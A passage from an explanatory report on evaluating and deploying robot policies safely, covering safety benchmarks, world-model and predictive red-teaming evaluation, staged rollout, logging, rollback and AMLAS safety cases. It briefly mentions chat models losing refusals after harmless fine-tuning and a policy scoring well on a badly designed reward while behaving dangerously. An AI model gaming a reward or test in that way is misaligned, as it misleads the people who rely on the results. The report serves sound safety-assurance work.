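The drop from 39.6% to 0.4% is large, and the average success on safe tasks didn't fall. But zero in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, and the robot may have begun the dangerous action in some runs without completing it. The refusal demonstrations also came from the same kind of paired scenes as the tests, so these results are weak evidence about unfamiliar hazards. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that looked and sounded alike.

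The same paired tasks exposed gaps in a runtime check. A vision-language model that judged each task caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but no property hazards, such as the risk that the robot would throw away a wallet. It also raised false alarms in a third of the safe versions of the fire scenes. A developer who saw only its average detection rate, 77%, wouldn't know about the missed property hazards.

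#### LIBERO-Safety

LIBERO-Safety concentrates more on physical danger. It has 75 simulated tasks in five groups, each with three levels of difficulty. Cui and colleagues trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, but kept the hardest level out of training. This table shows success without any violation at that level:

| Policy | Grasping objects safely | Working with a person | Avoiding obstacles on a table | Avoiding a hand holding an object |
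|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 4.0% | 0.7% | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.3% | 68.7% | 40.0% | 42.7% |
| π0 | 11.3% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| π0.5 | 35.3% | 83.3% | 56.7% | 51.3% |
| UniVLA | 10.7% | 22.0% | 34.7% | 19.3% |
| VLA-JEPA | 16.7% | 59.3% | 49.3% | 46.7% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 13.3% | 68.0% | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 19.3% | 73.3% | 52.7% | 50.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT's results show why the untrained level matters. The model grasped objects safely in 79.3% of runs at the middle level, where the objects moved to new positions, but in only 1.3% at the untrained level, where they also had unfamiliar orientations.

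A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean many collisions. In the last column, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of runs and collided in 10.0%, so almost 39% failed without a collision. Cui and colleagues describe robots that hesitated until time ran out, got stuck in awkward positions or picked up the wrong object. A conventional motion planner with full knowledge of the scene succeeded in 87% of runs and never collided, so most of the tasks were possible.

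More training data seemed to help a little. With 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50, π0.5's collision rate in this group fell from 12.7% to 10.0%. If each figure comes from the benchmark's usual 150 runs, collisions fell from 19 to 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rearranging objects more clearly reduced safety in the easiest tabletop tasks, where the collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3% while success barely changed.

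In the fifth group of tasks, a model must judge whether an instruction is safe, given a picture of the scene. On the hardest instructions, two models built for robots refused only 20% and 36% of the dangerous requests. Like the ASIMOV questions, these tasks test the model's judgement but not the robot's movements. The whole benchmark runs in simulation, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that it can't fully represent real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable people.

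### Making real runs go further

A developer who can do only a few hundred runs on a real robot may want to predict the results of further runs. One way is to run the policy inside a world model, which generates the camera images that the policy responds to.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) built such a system at Google DeepMind by training the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real runs of eight versions of a policy across five tasks on a two-armed robot. The system ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

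They also used an image editor to add unfamiliar backgrounds and objects, then recreated the scenes with real props. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Predicted rates can be wrong even when the correlation is high. If three policies really succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of runs, predictions of 45%, 40% and 35% have a correlation of 1.

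To test safety, the team generated scenes with hazards and looked for unsafe behaviour. In these scenes, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it shut a laptop with scissors still inside when told to close it. The real robot behaved the same way when the team recreated the scenes with props. These findings are useful, but the team gave no violation rates and didn't measure how many real dangers the simulator missed. Each run lasted only 8 seconds, and the simulator handled contact poorly, sometimes making an object appear from nowhere. People also had to score the videos.

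Later papers report even closer agreement on task success. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a world model whose predictions for six policies correlated at 0.983 with their real success rates. But the model received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the policies didn't have to react to its predicted images. *RoboWorld* (2026) did let the policies react, and its ranking of eight policies closely matched the real one. The evaluation took about 100 hours of computing on a high-end chip. Neither comparison measured safety violations.

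#### Predictive red teaming

Red teaming means deliberately searching for a system's weaknesses. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without simulating any movement. An image editor changes something in the robot's first camera image, such as the lighting. A program then measures how much the edited image differs from the policy's training images by comparing the policy's internal representations of them.

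If a policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, the program sets its threshold to flag 35% of ordinary images as unfamiliar. If it then flags 80 of 100 images with new lighting, it predicts a 20% success rate.

The team tested two grasping policies under 12 changed conditions, with more than 500 real runs. The predictions were off by 10 percentage points on average for one policy and 19 for the other. Some of that error comes from noise in the real results, since each condition had only about 20 runs. The method correctly predicted that one policy would work with a person standing nearby but do badly with a different table height. Changing the height by a few centimetres lowered its success rate from about 65% to 10%. The team then collected about an hour of extra demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions, which raised success rates there to between two and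 seven times their earlier level.

Majumdar and colleagues predicted task success, not harm. Their result with the person nearby means the robot still grasped its object, but not that it kept a safe distance. The method also can't detect changes the cameras don't show, such as a heavier object.

#### Combining simulated and real runs

Instead of trusting a simulator, a developer can measure its error and correct for it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some scenes both in simulation and on a real robot, then run many more in simulation only. In its simplest form, their estimate is

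average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired runs.

If the simulated average is 70% and the paired runs score 12 points lower in reality, the estimate is 58%. The method also gives a range with a stated confidence level. This range stays valid even if the simulator is poor, provided the scenes are a fair sample.

Badithela and colleagues tested it on picking up and placing objects. With 60 paired evaluations and a correlation of 0.72 between simulated and real scores, the range shrank from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. Matching that precision without simulation would have taken at least a quarter more real-world testing. With another policy and a correlation of 0.59, simulation reduced real-world testing by over 20%. When the correlation was close to zero, simulation didn't help. Adding more simulated runs also eventually stopped helping, because the paired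 runs limit how precisely the developer can know the simulator's error.

They didn't measure safety violations, and the method would save far fewer runs when violations are rare, because the simulator might miss them. If 60 paired runs show no violations in either setting, the simulator could still be missing violations in up to 5% of tasks. To show that it misses them in fewer than 1% of tasks, the developer would need about 299 paired runs without a violation, as many as without a simulator.

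#### Comparing policies with early stopping

Some comparisons have an obvious winner after a few runs. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called STEP that lets a developer stop early without raising the risk of a wrong conclusion. The developer sets a maximum number of runs and an acceptable error rate in advance. After each pair of runs, the test either identifies the better policy or continues to another pair. If neither policy has a clear lead at the maximum, the test ends without a winner.

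STEP uses real outcomes rather than predicted ones. In simulations and experiments on real robots, it needed up to 32% fewer runs than the best existing methods, with the largest reductions when the policies were closely matched. It handles only pass-or-fail results, but *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to more detailed scores and tests it on over 4,500 real runs.

Snyder and colleagues used STEP to compare success rates. A developer could also use it to compare how often two policies violate a rule, but the result would show only which policy is safer. Both might exceed the 1% limit, so the safer policy still has to pass the release test.

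### How repeated tuning spoils a test

Suppose a team makes 20 versions of its policy, all with a true violation rate of 1% per run. Each version has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. If the team tests all 20, there is a 63% chance that at least one will do so, although none is safer than the others.

Choosing the best result has the same effect on a smaller scale. In Fan and colleagues' safety training, the three trained versions were safe in 90.8% of runs on average, and the best was safe in 94.5%. They report both figures, but a team that published only the higher one would probably overstate what its training method achieves.

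Tuning can also fit a policy to the test itself. If the dummy hand always reaches in from the left, developers who keep fixing failures may end up with an arm that avoids hands only on that side. The arm would score better without being any safer for a child reaching in from the right. Fan and colleagues used different starting positions for training and testing, which prevents the policy from memorising exact scenes. But the tasks, simulator and safety rules stayed the same, so the result doesn't show how the policy would behave in a different kitchen.

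Developers still need frequent feedback, so they should have one set of tests for daily use and another for the release decision. People outside the training team should choose the scenes for the release tests and keep them hidden from that team, as with the verification data. If a version fails, the testers can hand over the recordings so the training team can see exactly what happened and fix it. The testers can then move those scenes to the daily set and draw new ones for the next release test.

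The test plan should also limit how many versions can go through the final test, and require more clean runs from each version when more are allowed. With up to five versions, each would need 459 clean runs instead of 299 so that the total chance of passing a policy at the 1% limit stays below 5%.

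## Releasing in steps, monitoring and updating the model

A policy that passes its release test has behaved safely in a few hundred runs, in scenes that testers chose. Real homes contain people and objects that testers didn't anticipate, so developers can release a robot in steps and let it near more people as the evidence grows. For high-risk tasks, *Physical AI* recommends starting in simulation or a restricted workspace and widening the scope gradually. It treats deployment results as established only when they recur across independent tasks and different batches of objects, and over sustained operation.

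### Three steps for the kitchen arm

Each step needs criteria for starting it and for moving on, and the developer should write them down in advance. For the kitchen arm they might look like this, with invented figures:

| Step | Who can be near the arm | To start | To move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced trial | Nobody. Dummy hands stand in for people. | The arm has passed its release tests and its emergency stop works. | 1,000 clearings in new layouts with no severe violation and at most 4 dangerous approaches. The arm finishes at least 80% unaided. |
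| Supervised site | Trained adults, with an operator who can stop the arm | Runtime protection has caught 299 dangerous approaches to a dummy without a miss. | 30,000 clearings with no hard contact. The arm still finishes at least 80% unaided, and takeovers are not rising. |
| Wider operating domain | Families, at first only those without small children | The arm has passed separate tests for each new kind of home. | There is no final step. Monitoring continues for as long as the arm works. |

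The supervised site takes longest because the limit on hard contacts is 1 in 10,000 tasks, and it takes about 30,000 tasks without one to support that limit. Ten arms that each clear 20 tables a day would need 150 days. A developer who changed the policy every month would collect only about 6,000 tasks per version, enough to support a rate below 1 in 2,000. The developer therefore has to keep the same version for most of this step or supervise the arms for longer.

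The arm can look safer than it is when operators take over to prevent impacts. The developer should count a takeover just before an impact as a hard contact, as in the release tests, unless there is good evidence that the arm would have stopped by itself.

The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to deploy up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). This condition protects workers only if a trial must meet safety limits to count as successful.

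### What to log and which requirement it tests

An engineer reading the log should be able to get from any event to the requirement it concerns:

| Signal | What to record | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Force, speed, distance and video, including the seconds before | The limit that the arm broke, such as 1 hard contact in 10,000 tasks |
| Near miss | How close the arm came to causing harm | The limit for that harm |
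| Filter intervention | The policy's command and the command that replaced it | The policy's own limit of 1 dangerous approach in 100 tasks |
| Human takeover | Its start, end and reason, and what happened next | Depends on the reason |
| Input unlike the training data | The image and a score for how unusual it is | Whether the arm is still inside its operating domain |

Every entry also needs the versions of the policy, filter and hardware, or nobody can tell which robot the evidence describes.

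Whether an event counts as a near miss shouldn't depend on luck. Chen and colleagues' "commit" event is a good example to follow, because it counts even if the robot has dropped the object on the way.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, describes a log that records whether the policy or an operator was acting in each frame. Its training process filters out some actions around each handover, when people hesitate or move abruptly. This filtering makes sense for training, but a safety log should keep those moments because they show what alarmed the operator. It should also keep failed attempts in full.

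The reason for a takeover matters because many takeovers have nothing to do with danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. As instructed, they tended to step in when it stopped making progress, so the result doesn't show how people react to a hazard. Their corrections were also unreliable, with the person's action better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases. To record the reason for a takeover, an operator could press a "stuck" or "unsafe" button, and an engineer could check a sample of the answers against the video.

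### What triggers a limit, a stop or a return to an earlier step

One hard contact with a person should stop every robot running the same version until the team knows the cause. Dangerous approaches are more common, so the developer needs a threshold for them. The release test allowed 3 in 773 tasks, and the developer can apply the same test to each block of 773 tasks in operation:

| Dangerous approaches in 773 tasks | Response |
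|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Carry on. |
| 4 to 13 | Lower the arm's speed near people and investigate. |
| 14 or more | Return the arm to a supervised site. |

A policy exactly at the limit of 1 in 100 would produce a count of 14 or more less than 3% of the time, so such a count is strong evidence that the policy is over the limit. A count of four is much weaker evidence, because a policy with an acceptable true rate of 1 in 200 would reach four in about half of all blocks. But the developer had to show before release that the arm was within its limit, and a record with four no longer shows this, so a temporary speed limit is reasonable.

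The developer can respond to unusual inputs before anything goes wrong. For example, if a glass table in one home produces many of them, the developer can restrict the arm in that home to tasks away from the table until testers have tested the arm with a glass table.

Stopping a task doesn't remove a danger the robot has already created. Tsai and colleagues would keep a restriction until there is evidence that the danger has gone. If a robot arm has been cutting raw chicken and someone interrupts the washing-up, a log entry reading "knife cleaned" isn't enough to let it cut salad.

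### How a steady success rate can hide more takeovers

Suppose ten supervised arms clear 1,000 tables a month between them:

| Month | Tables cleared, with or without help | Tasks with a takeover | Tables cleared unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 5% | 92% |
| 2 | 96% | 10% | 87% |
| 3 | 96% | 20% | 78% |

The overall success rate stays the same because operators intervene to save most of the tasks that the arm would have failed. By the third month, the arm no longer meets the 80% requirement for unaided work, and without operators its success rate would be much lower than the overall rate.

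*Mulligan* (2026) shows how large this effect can be on real robots. Operators and robots together completed 98% of 1,009 attempts at three tasks, and at least 90% in every round of training, although the policies had low success rates at first. The policies needed less help as they learned, but the team's success rate alone would not have shown this. It would have looked much the same if the policies had been getting worse.

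*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends reporting success together with an intervention rate, which it defines as

(1/N) × sum over attempts of (time steps with an intervention ÷ all time steps),

where N is the number of attempts. This measures the operators' workload better than it measures danger. A two-minute clearing has 6,000 steps at 50 a second, and pulling the arm away from a hand might take 25. If every clearing needed such a rescue, the rate would be 0.4%. An arm that needed an operator to do one whole clearing in 100, and no other help, would score 1%. Developers should therefore also report the share of tasks with at least one safety takeover.

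A falling intervention rate shows that the robot is improving only if the rules for intervening stay the same. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a system that detects failures and calls for human help. The system cut its intervention rate by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of fine-tuning, compared with 8.8 for an earlier method. But it started from a higher rate, partly because it rewinds the robot after a failure, which takes more human effort. A developer could also lower the rate without improving the robot, by making the failure detector less sensitive.

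Takeovers can cause failures too. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a supervising model monitored a robot policy and intervened when it detected a problem. The supervisor had intervened in every task that the policy completed alone but failed under supervision. In one case, it apparently mistook normal work for a stall and told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using. Most of the problems occurred during the grasp, retry or handover after an intervention, so a log that ends when the operator returns control won't record them.

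### Why improving one task can undo safe behaviour on another

Fine-tuning changes parameters that the policy uses for many tasks. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the kitchen arm on 200 fast demonstrations of loading a dishwasher, with nobody else in the room. Training makes the policy match those recordings, and none of them shows the arm slowing down beside a seated guest. The arm might then load the dishwasher well but clear the table too fast when a guest is sitting there.

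How often this happens to robots is unknown. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how much safe behaviour a robot policy trained to be safe keeps after it is fine-tuned on an unrelated, harmless task.

In the closest study, by Chen and colleagues, policies completed more hazardous tasks as training on safe tasks made them more skilful, but nobody had first taught the policies to refuse. The result shows that danger grew with skill, not that a safeguard weakened. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on actions may suppress or bypass what the underlying model knows about danger. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes the related risk that turning a vision-language model into a robot policy overwrites its general knowledge.

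Research on other kinds of model gives stronger grounds for concern. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes chat models that refuse harmful requests but comply far more often after fine-tuning on harmless data, sometimes on as few as 100 examples. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) extends the concern to models that also take images. But refusing a written request is a different skill from slowing a robot arm, so these results can't predict how much safe behavior a robot would lose.

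*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports, however, that large pretrained policies keep their old skills much better than smaller ones when they learn tasks in sequence. But its tests measure whether the robot can still do its old tasks, which it could do while hitting things. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) argues that existing tests overestimate how well policies resist forgetting, although its own method handled ten real tasks in a row. One common protection against forgetting is experience replay, which mixes recordings of old tasks into the new training data. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) raises the possibility that replay protects old tasks only in familiar conditions, so it retests them in altered scenes. This matters more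 for safety than for ordinary task skill because hazards often involve unfamiliar conditions.

Replaying safety data as well is a sensible precaution. Mixing Chen and colleagues' refusal demonstrations with an equal number of ordinary ones greatly reduced hazardous actions in a single round of training. No one has tested whether the same mixture would protect a policy through ten updates, but a developer can find out with little effort by counting dangerous approaches before and after each update.

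### Which tests to repeat after an update

An update can also break the protections around the policy. The kitchen arm's braking distance of 50 centimetres, for example, assumes a speed of 1 metre per second. If the new policy moves at 1.5, the same 0.2-second delay means that braking starts 10 centimetres too late. Another survey with the same main title, *Physical AI*, therefore recommends testing the updated policy together with its monitor, filter and fallback. What has to be repeated depends on the change:

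| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New policy | All release tests, the filter's miss rate on the new policy's own dangerous approaches, and the threshold for unusual inputs |
| New camera, gripper or motor | Distance estimates, braking and contact force, then the release tests |
| New filter settings | The filter's miss rate, task success and unnecessary stops |
| New kind of home | The hazard analysis, then staged scenes for any new hazards |

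For the policy itself, the developer should run the old and new versions from the same starting scenes and compare them one by one. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) uses this kind of pairing to study changes in the middle of a task, and sorts each pair into four outcomes. The same method works for updates. Here is an invented comparison over 300 scenes, where a success must be free of violations:

| Outcome | Scenes |
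|---|---|
| Both versions succeed | 225 |
| Only the new version succeeds | 30 |
| Only the old version succeeds | 15 |
| Neither succeeds | 30 |

An update may raise the success rate from 80% to 85% and still fail 15 scenes that the previous model completed. If 12 of those scenes have a child reaching across the table, the developer should reject the update. Policies vary from run to run, so the developer should repeat the 15 scenes several times before deciding.

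Such tests protect only the behaviour they cover. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that damage to untested skills can go unnoticed, which is a reason to keep adding scenes from the operating log to the tests.

### Introducing an update and rolling it back

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) compares checking an update before release with reacting afterwards. Researchers deliberately inserted worse versions of a robot's skills. Performance in use did not drop when updates were checked before release, but unchecked bad versions reduced the reward by about 14.5%. The system usually recovered after roughly one more round of training, though in one of twelve cases it did not recover during the test. The case for checking first is stronger when people are nearby, because more training can restore lost reward but cannot undo an injury.

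*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a trial period for updates, in which the robot tries the new policy for a set number of attempts and falls back on the old one when needed. If the new policy misses any requirement, the system returns to the old one. This works well for checking success rates, but a trial of 50 attempts would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts.

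A developer with 500 robot arms could release an update to ten of them first. At 20 tasks a day each, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks would appear about every five days. If all 500 arms received the update at once, the same fault would occur about ten times on the first day. Starting with ten arms delays the discovery of the fault but exposes far fewer people to it.

Rolling back takes more than reinstalling an old file:

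1. Each arm puts down what it is holding and moves to a safe position.
2. The developer blocks new tasks on every arm with the faulty version.
3. The arms receive the last approved policy with the filter settings and thresholds that testers approved alongside it.
4. Engineers check a few arms before the rest resume work.

The developer has to keep those older packages and practise restoring them. Restoring one can still fail if the hardware has changed in the meantime, because testers may never have tried the old policy with a new gripper. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring the software doesn't repair anything the robot has broken.

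### What robot developers publish about their own practice

In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, sets out two principles for AI safety. One is to measure how safely the AI performs, including how well the system detects the AI's failures, and to manage the risks that remain. The other is to monitor deployed robots for poor performance, unanticipated conditions and gradual changes in the model's behaviour. These are statements of policy, and the article gives no failure rates or monitoring results.

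Agility reports that the third generation of its Digit robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company added an external safety controller, but this created a new hazard because the robot could fall if it lost contact with the controller. Agility then put a safety computer on the robot and added a controlled stop that works before the power cuts out. It still judged this insufficient, so it remains at the fenced step of release, with every deployed robot behind physical barriers. Working near people without barriers is a goal for the fifth generation.

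Google DeepMind releases its robot models in tiers. According to Parada, it made its reasoning model generally available in July 2026 but gave only early-access partners the models that move robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a summary document for one of those models, states that the company tracked collision rates, motion quality and performance in unfamiliar conditions. It publishes only success rates, which reached 53.3% on one robot and 75.6% on another, so a partner can't tell how often either robot hit something. The document usefully specifies that the evaluation excludes mobile robots. A developer who put this model on the kitchen arm's wheeled base would therefore have to start the safety testing again.

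Boston Dynamics describes an onboard system that pauses its Atlas humanoid when a person comes within a certain radius, so that the robot can work without a fence. Its *Atlas evolution from research robot to industrial humanoid* reports a trial of Atlas at a Hyundai car plant in Georgia. Judging how well the pause worked there would require knowing how often people entered the radius and how often Atlas failed to stop. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to release Atlas in stages, starting in 2028 with tasks that have "proven safety and quality benefits", such as sorting parts, and moving on to assembly by 2030, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026).

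1X is taking its NEO humanoid straight into homes. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, calls safety the priority and wants feedback from early homes, according to Humanoid.guide's *1x CEO talks about putting humanoid in homes*. At scheduled times, a 1X employee can remotely guide NEO through tasks it can't do alone. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* reports that the company had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch. Without that information, a customer can't tell how much of the housework NEO's policy did.

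Figure made the most specific promise when it announced a centre for humanoid safety in January 2025, as Culverhouse (2025) reported in *Figure AI intends to ship 100,000 humanoids by 2029*. According to Kowatek's *Figure AI details plan to improve humanoid robot safety in the workplace*, the plan included tests of stability and of how well the robot detects people and pets, with quarterly reports on "our successes and failures". Robert Gruendel, who made that promise, is now suing the company. No quarterly report seems to be publicly available. Figure has since described softer coverings and a safer battery for Figure 03, its home robot, but the only result it published from its household trials is a completion count.

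## Keeping records that show what was done at each stage

A reviewer needs process evidence, meaning records made during development that show who did what at each stage, and with what result. These records let the reviewer judge how a company chose its trials, how many versions of the policy it tried and what it did about the failures. A completion count like Figure's doesn't show any of this, because test results are outcome evidence and show only how the robot behaved.

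A log of 299 runs without a dangerous approach is much weaker evidence if the developer tested 20 versions and handed over the log of one that passed. Only the records of the other tests would show that this had happened.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. It can be long. Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, cites an air traffic control system whose safety case ran to more than 500 pages and referred to about 400 other documents.

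The argument starts with one claim and divides it into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it. Engineers often draw this as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses different shapes for claims, evidence and assumptions. For the kitchen arm, the main claim might be that the policy makes a dangerous approach in at most 1 task in 100, in homes within its operating domain. The rest could look like this:

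| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The limit of 1 in 100 follows from a hazard. | The hazard analysis, and the calculation that divided the requirement between the policy and runtime protection |
| The training data cover people near the arm. | The data requirements, and the results of checking the recordings against them |
| The developers had good reasons to choose this version. | A log of every version they trained, with internal test results |
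| This version meets the limit in tests its developers hadn't seen. | The test results, and a record of who had access to the scenes |
| It still meets the limit on the finished robot. | Tests on the robot's own computer, cameras and motors |

A missing record weakens the main claim. Without the record of access, for example, readers can't rule out that the clean test runs came from scenes the developers had already trained on.

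### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York method that supplied the data requirements for the kitchen arm, is a process for building this kind of argument while developers build the model. It has six stages. Hawkins and colleagues list 34 items in all, of which 12 are argument templates or finished arguments. The table gives the most important of the others:

| Stage | Question it answers | Main records | What they cannot show |
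|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | What does the robot's safety require of the trained model? | Descriptions of the robot and its operating domain, and the safety requirements allocated to the model | That the hazard analysis found every hazard. AMLAS assumes that the system's requirements are correct. |
| 2. Safety requirements | Which measurable limits express this? | The model's safety requirements, and the results of checking them by expert review or simulation | That any model can meet them |
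| 3. Data management | Are the data good enough to train and test the model? | Data requirements and their justification, three separate data sets, a log of how the team made them, and validation results | How a policy trained on the data will behave |
| 4. Model learning | How did the developers make and choose the model? | The development log and internal test results | How the model copes with tests its developers didn't design |
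| 5. Verification | Does the model meet its requirements in independent tests? | Verification results, and a log of the tests and how the team kept them hidden | How the model behaves in conditions outside the tests, or as part of the whole robot |
| 6. Deployment | Does the model still meet them inside the robot? | Test scenarios, integration test results and a log of the model's errors | That homes, users and hardware will stay the same |

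*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with an imagined self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. The car has to detect a sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. In stage 2, the team replaces all three requirements with a minimum of 0.90 on a single score that combines detection and position. A model can fail one requirement and still reach that minimum by doing well on the others. The stage 2 record therefore has to show that a model scoring 0.90 would meet all three, as Paterson and colleagues ask.

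Later records can expose mistakes that a test score would not. The images in the example come from Germany, but the car will drive in Britain, so someone has to find and remove the signs that British roads don't use. In stage 6, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the software that stores the model's numbers less precisely, and the team has to repeat the tests on that computer. A developer who compresses a VLA to run on a robot would have to do the same.

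Teams often have to return to an earlier stage because of work at a later one. Paterson and colleagues describe a new hazard that emerged once an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer was in clinical use. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team reconsidered its original hazard analysis.

AMLAS has limits for a robot like the kitchen arm. It covers only the trained model, so the developer needs other methods for the brakes, the safety filter and the robot as a whole. It was also designed mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. This fits imitation learning from recorded demonstrations fairly closely, but not reinforcement learning. The 2025 version also mostly leaves out large language models, which are part of most VLAs. A developer who fine-tunes somebody else's VLA would have to leave most of the stage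 3 records for pretraining blank.

### Why a separate team writes the verification plan

AMLAS divides the data into three sets. Developers train candidate models on the first and compare them on the second, but they never see the third, which is used for verification. This is because, according to Hawkins and colleagues, developers can add almost any single test case to the training data and find a model that handles it, but that model may still fail on similar cases.

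Paterson and colleagues allow verification data to contain a far larger share of difficult cases than the robot would normally meet, because the people who collect it are trying to make the model fail. As with the kitchen arm's staged scenes, the resulting failure rate doesn't estimate how often the robot will fail in ordinary use.

The separation the two groups need depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Separate data may be enough for a low-risk model, but Hawkins and colleagues suggest separate teams or even separate organisations for a more dangerous one. They also require a log of the steps taken to keep the verification data from the developers. Keeping verification data separate is harder with a VLA, because its pretraining data might include scenes from public benchmarks. Using scenes made after the model's training ended avoids that problem.

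In reinforcement learning, the verification team has to hide its test plan from the developers, as well as its data. A robot that learns in a simulator generates its own data, so a developer who knows how the test missions begin can train it on as many of them as needed. If the plan is to start a vehicle 25 centimetres from an obstacle, the developer can train it on that start thousands of times without making it any better at starting from 40 centimetres. The developers still know the safety requirements, but not how the verification team will test them.

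### AMLAS-RL and the delivery vehicle

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. The adapted version, AMLAS-RL, keeps the six stages but replaces the three data sets of stage 3 with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. The development log has to include the reward, because a policy can score well on a badly designed reward while behaving dangerously. Once the robot is in use, the error log has to record sequences of actions, because a single action may look harmless.

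Their example is a simulated vehicle with two driven wheels that has to deliver goods. Each mission starts with the vehicle, its goal, eight unsafe zones and one obstacle in random positions. The policy receives 48 distance readings, 16 each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle, and sets the speed of each wheel. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep, whatever it does.

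A HAZOP study found that about 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, added up over a mission, could put the goods at substantial risk. A collision ends the mission, and the people who have to retrieve a damaged vehicle may be at risk. The team set three requirements:

1. The vehicle reaches its goal before it runs out of energy with a probability of at least 0.6.
2. It spends no more than 20 timesteps in an unsafe zone.
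3. It collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

The training plan called for 500 practice missions of up to 500 timesteps each, twice as long as the energy supply allows, to give the policy more time to explore. The reward added points for getting closer to the goal and subtracted 0.1 points for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The limit of 20 timesteps was not part of the reward, so the vehicle lost the same 0.1 points for its first timestep in a zone as for its twenty-first.

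The development team then ran 1,000 random missions and judged that the policy met all three requirements. The verification team ran 500 more random missions, and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

It also used model checking, in which a program calculates probabilities from a simplified description of the vehicle. The description includes how the mission is going, how much energy is left, and how far the vehicle is from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The team used 5,000 further missions to estimate the chance of moving from each situation to the next.

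| Test | Reached the goal | Average timesteps in unsafe zones | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 20 in a mission | At most 10% |
| Internal tests (1,000 missions) | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| General verification (500 missions) | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Starting near the obstacle (250 missions) | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed everywhere except near the obstacle, where it missed the first two requirements. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to stage 3 to reconsider all three plans. The failure is a good argument for a separate verification plan, since the random missions had not revealed the problem. When the developers start again, they will know about the starts near the obstacle, so the verification team will also need new tests.

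### Auditing the vehicle's records

The records support some of the paper's conclusions much better than others. The success rate is the easiest to check. The vehicle reached its goal in 602 of 1,000 internal missions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%. A vehicle with a true rate of 58% would succeed at least 602 times about one time in twelve. The developers would have needed about 626 successes to support a rate of at least 60% with 95% confidence.

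More missions might not have helped, because the vehicle's success rate is so close to the 60% limit. If its true rate were 60.4%, the developers would need about 40,000 missions for an even chance of showing that it exceeds 60%. That may be feasible in a simulator, but improving the policy would be more useful.

The vehicle's first failure near the obstacle also doesn't establish for certain that it performs worse there. If it performed as well there as in the general tests, it would do this badly about one time in six. Sending it back is still the right decision, because the team has to show that the vehicle meets its requirement, and these missions don't show that.

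The collision results are better. The 27 collisions in 500 random missions are strong evidence that the true rate is below 10%. Near the obstacle, the vehicle collided in 19 of 250 missions, but a vehicle with a true rate of exactly 10% would have 19 or fewer collisions about 12% of the time. The paper counts this requirement as met in all the tests, but the results near the obstacle, where a collision matters most, do not prove it by the usual 95% standard.

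#### An average used to test a limit

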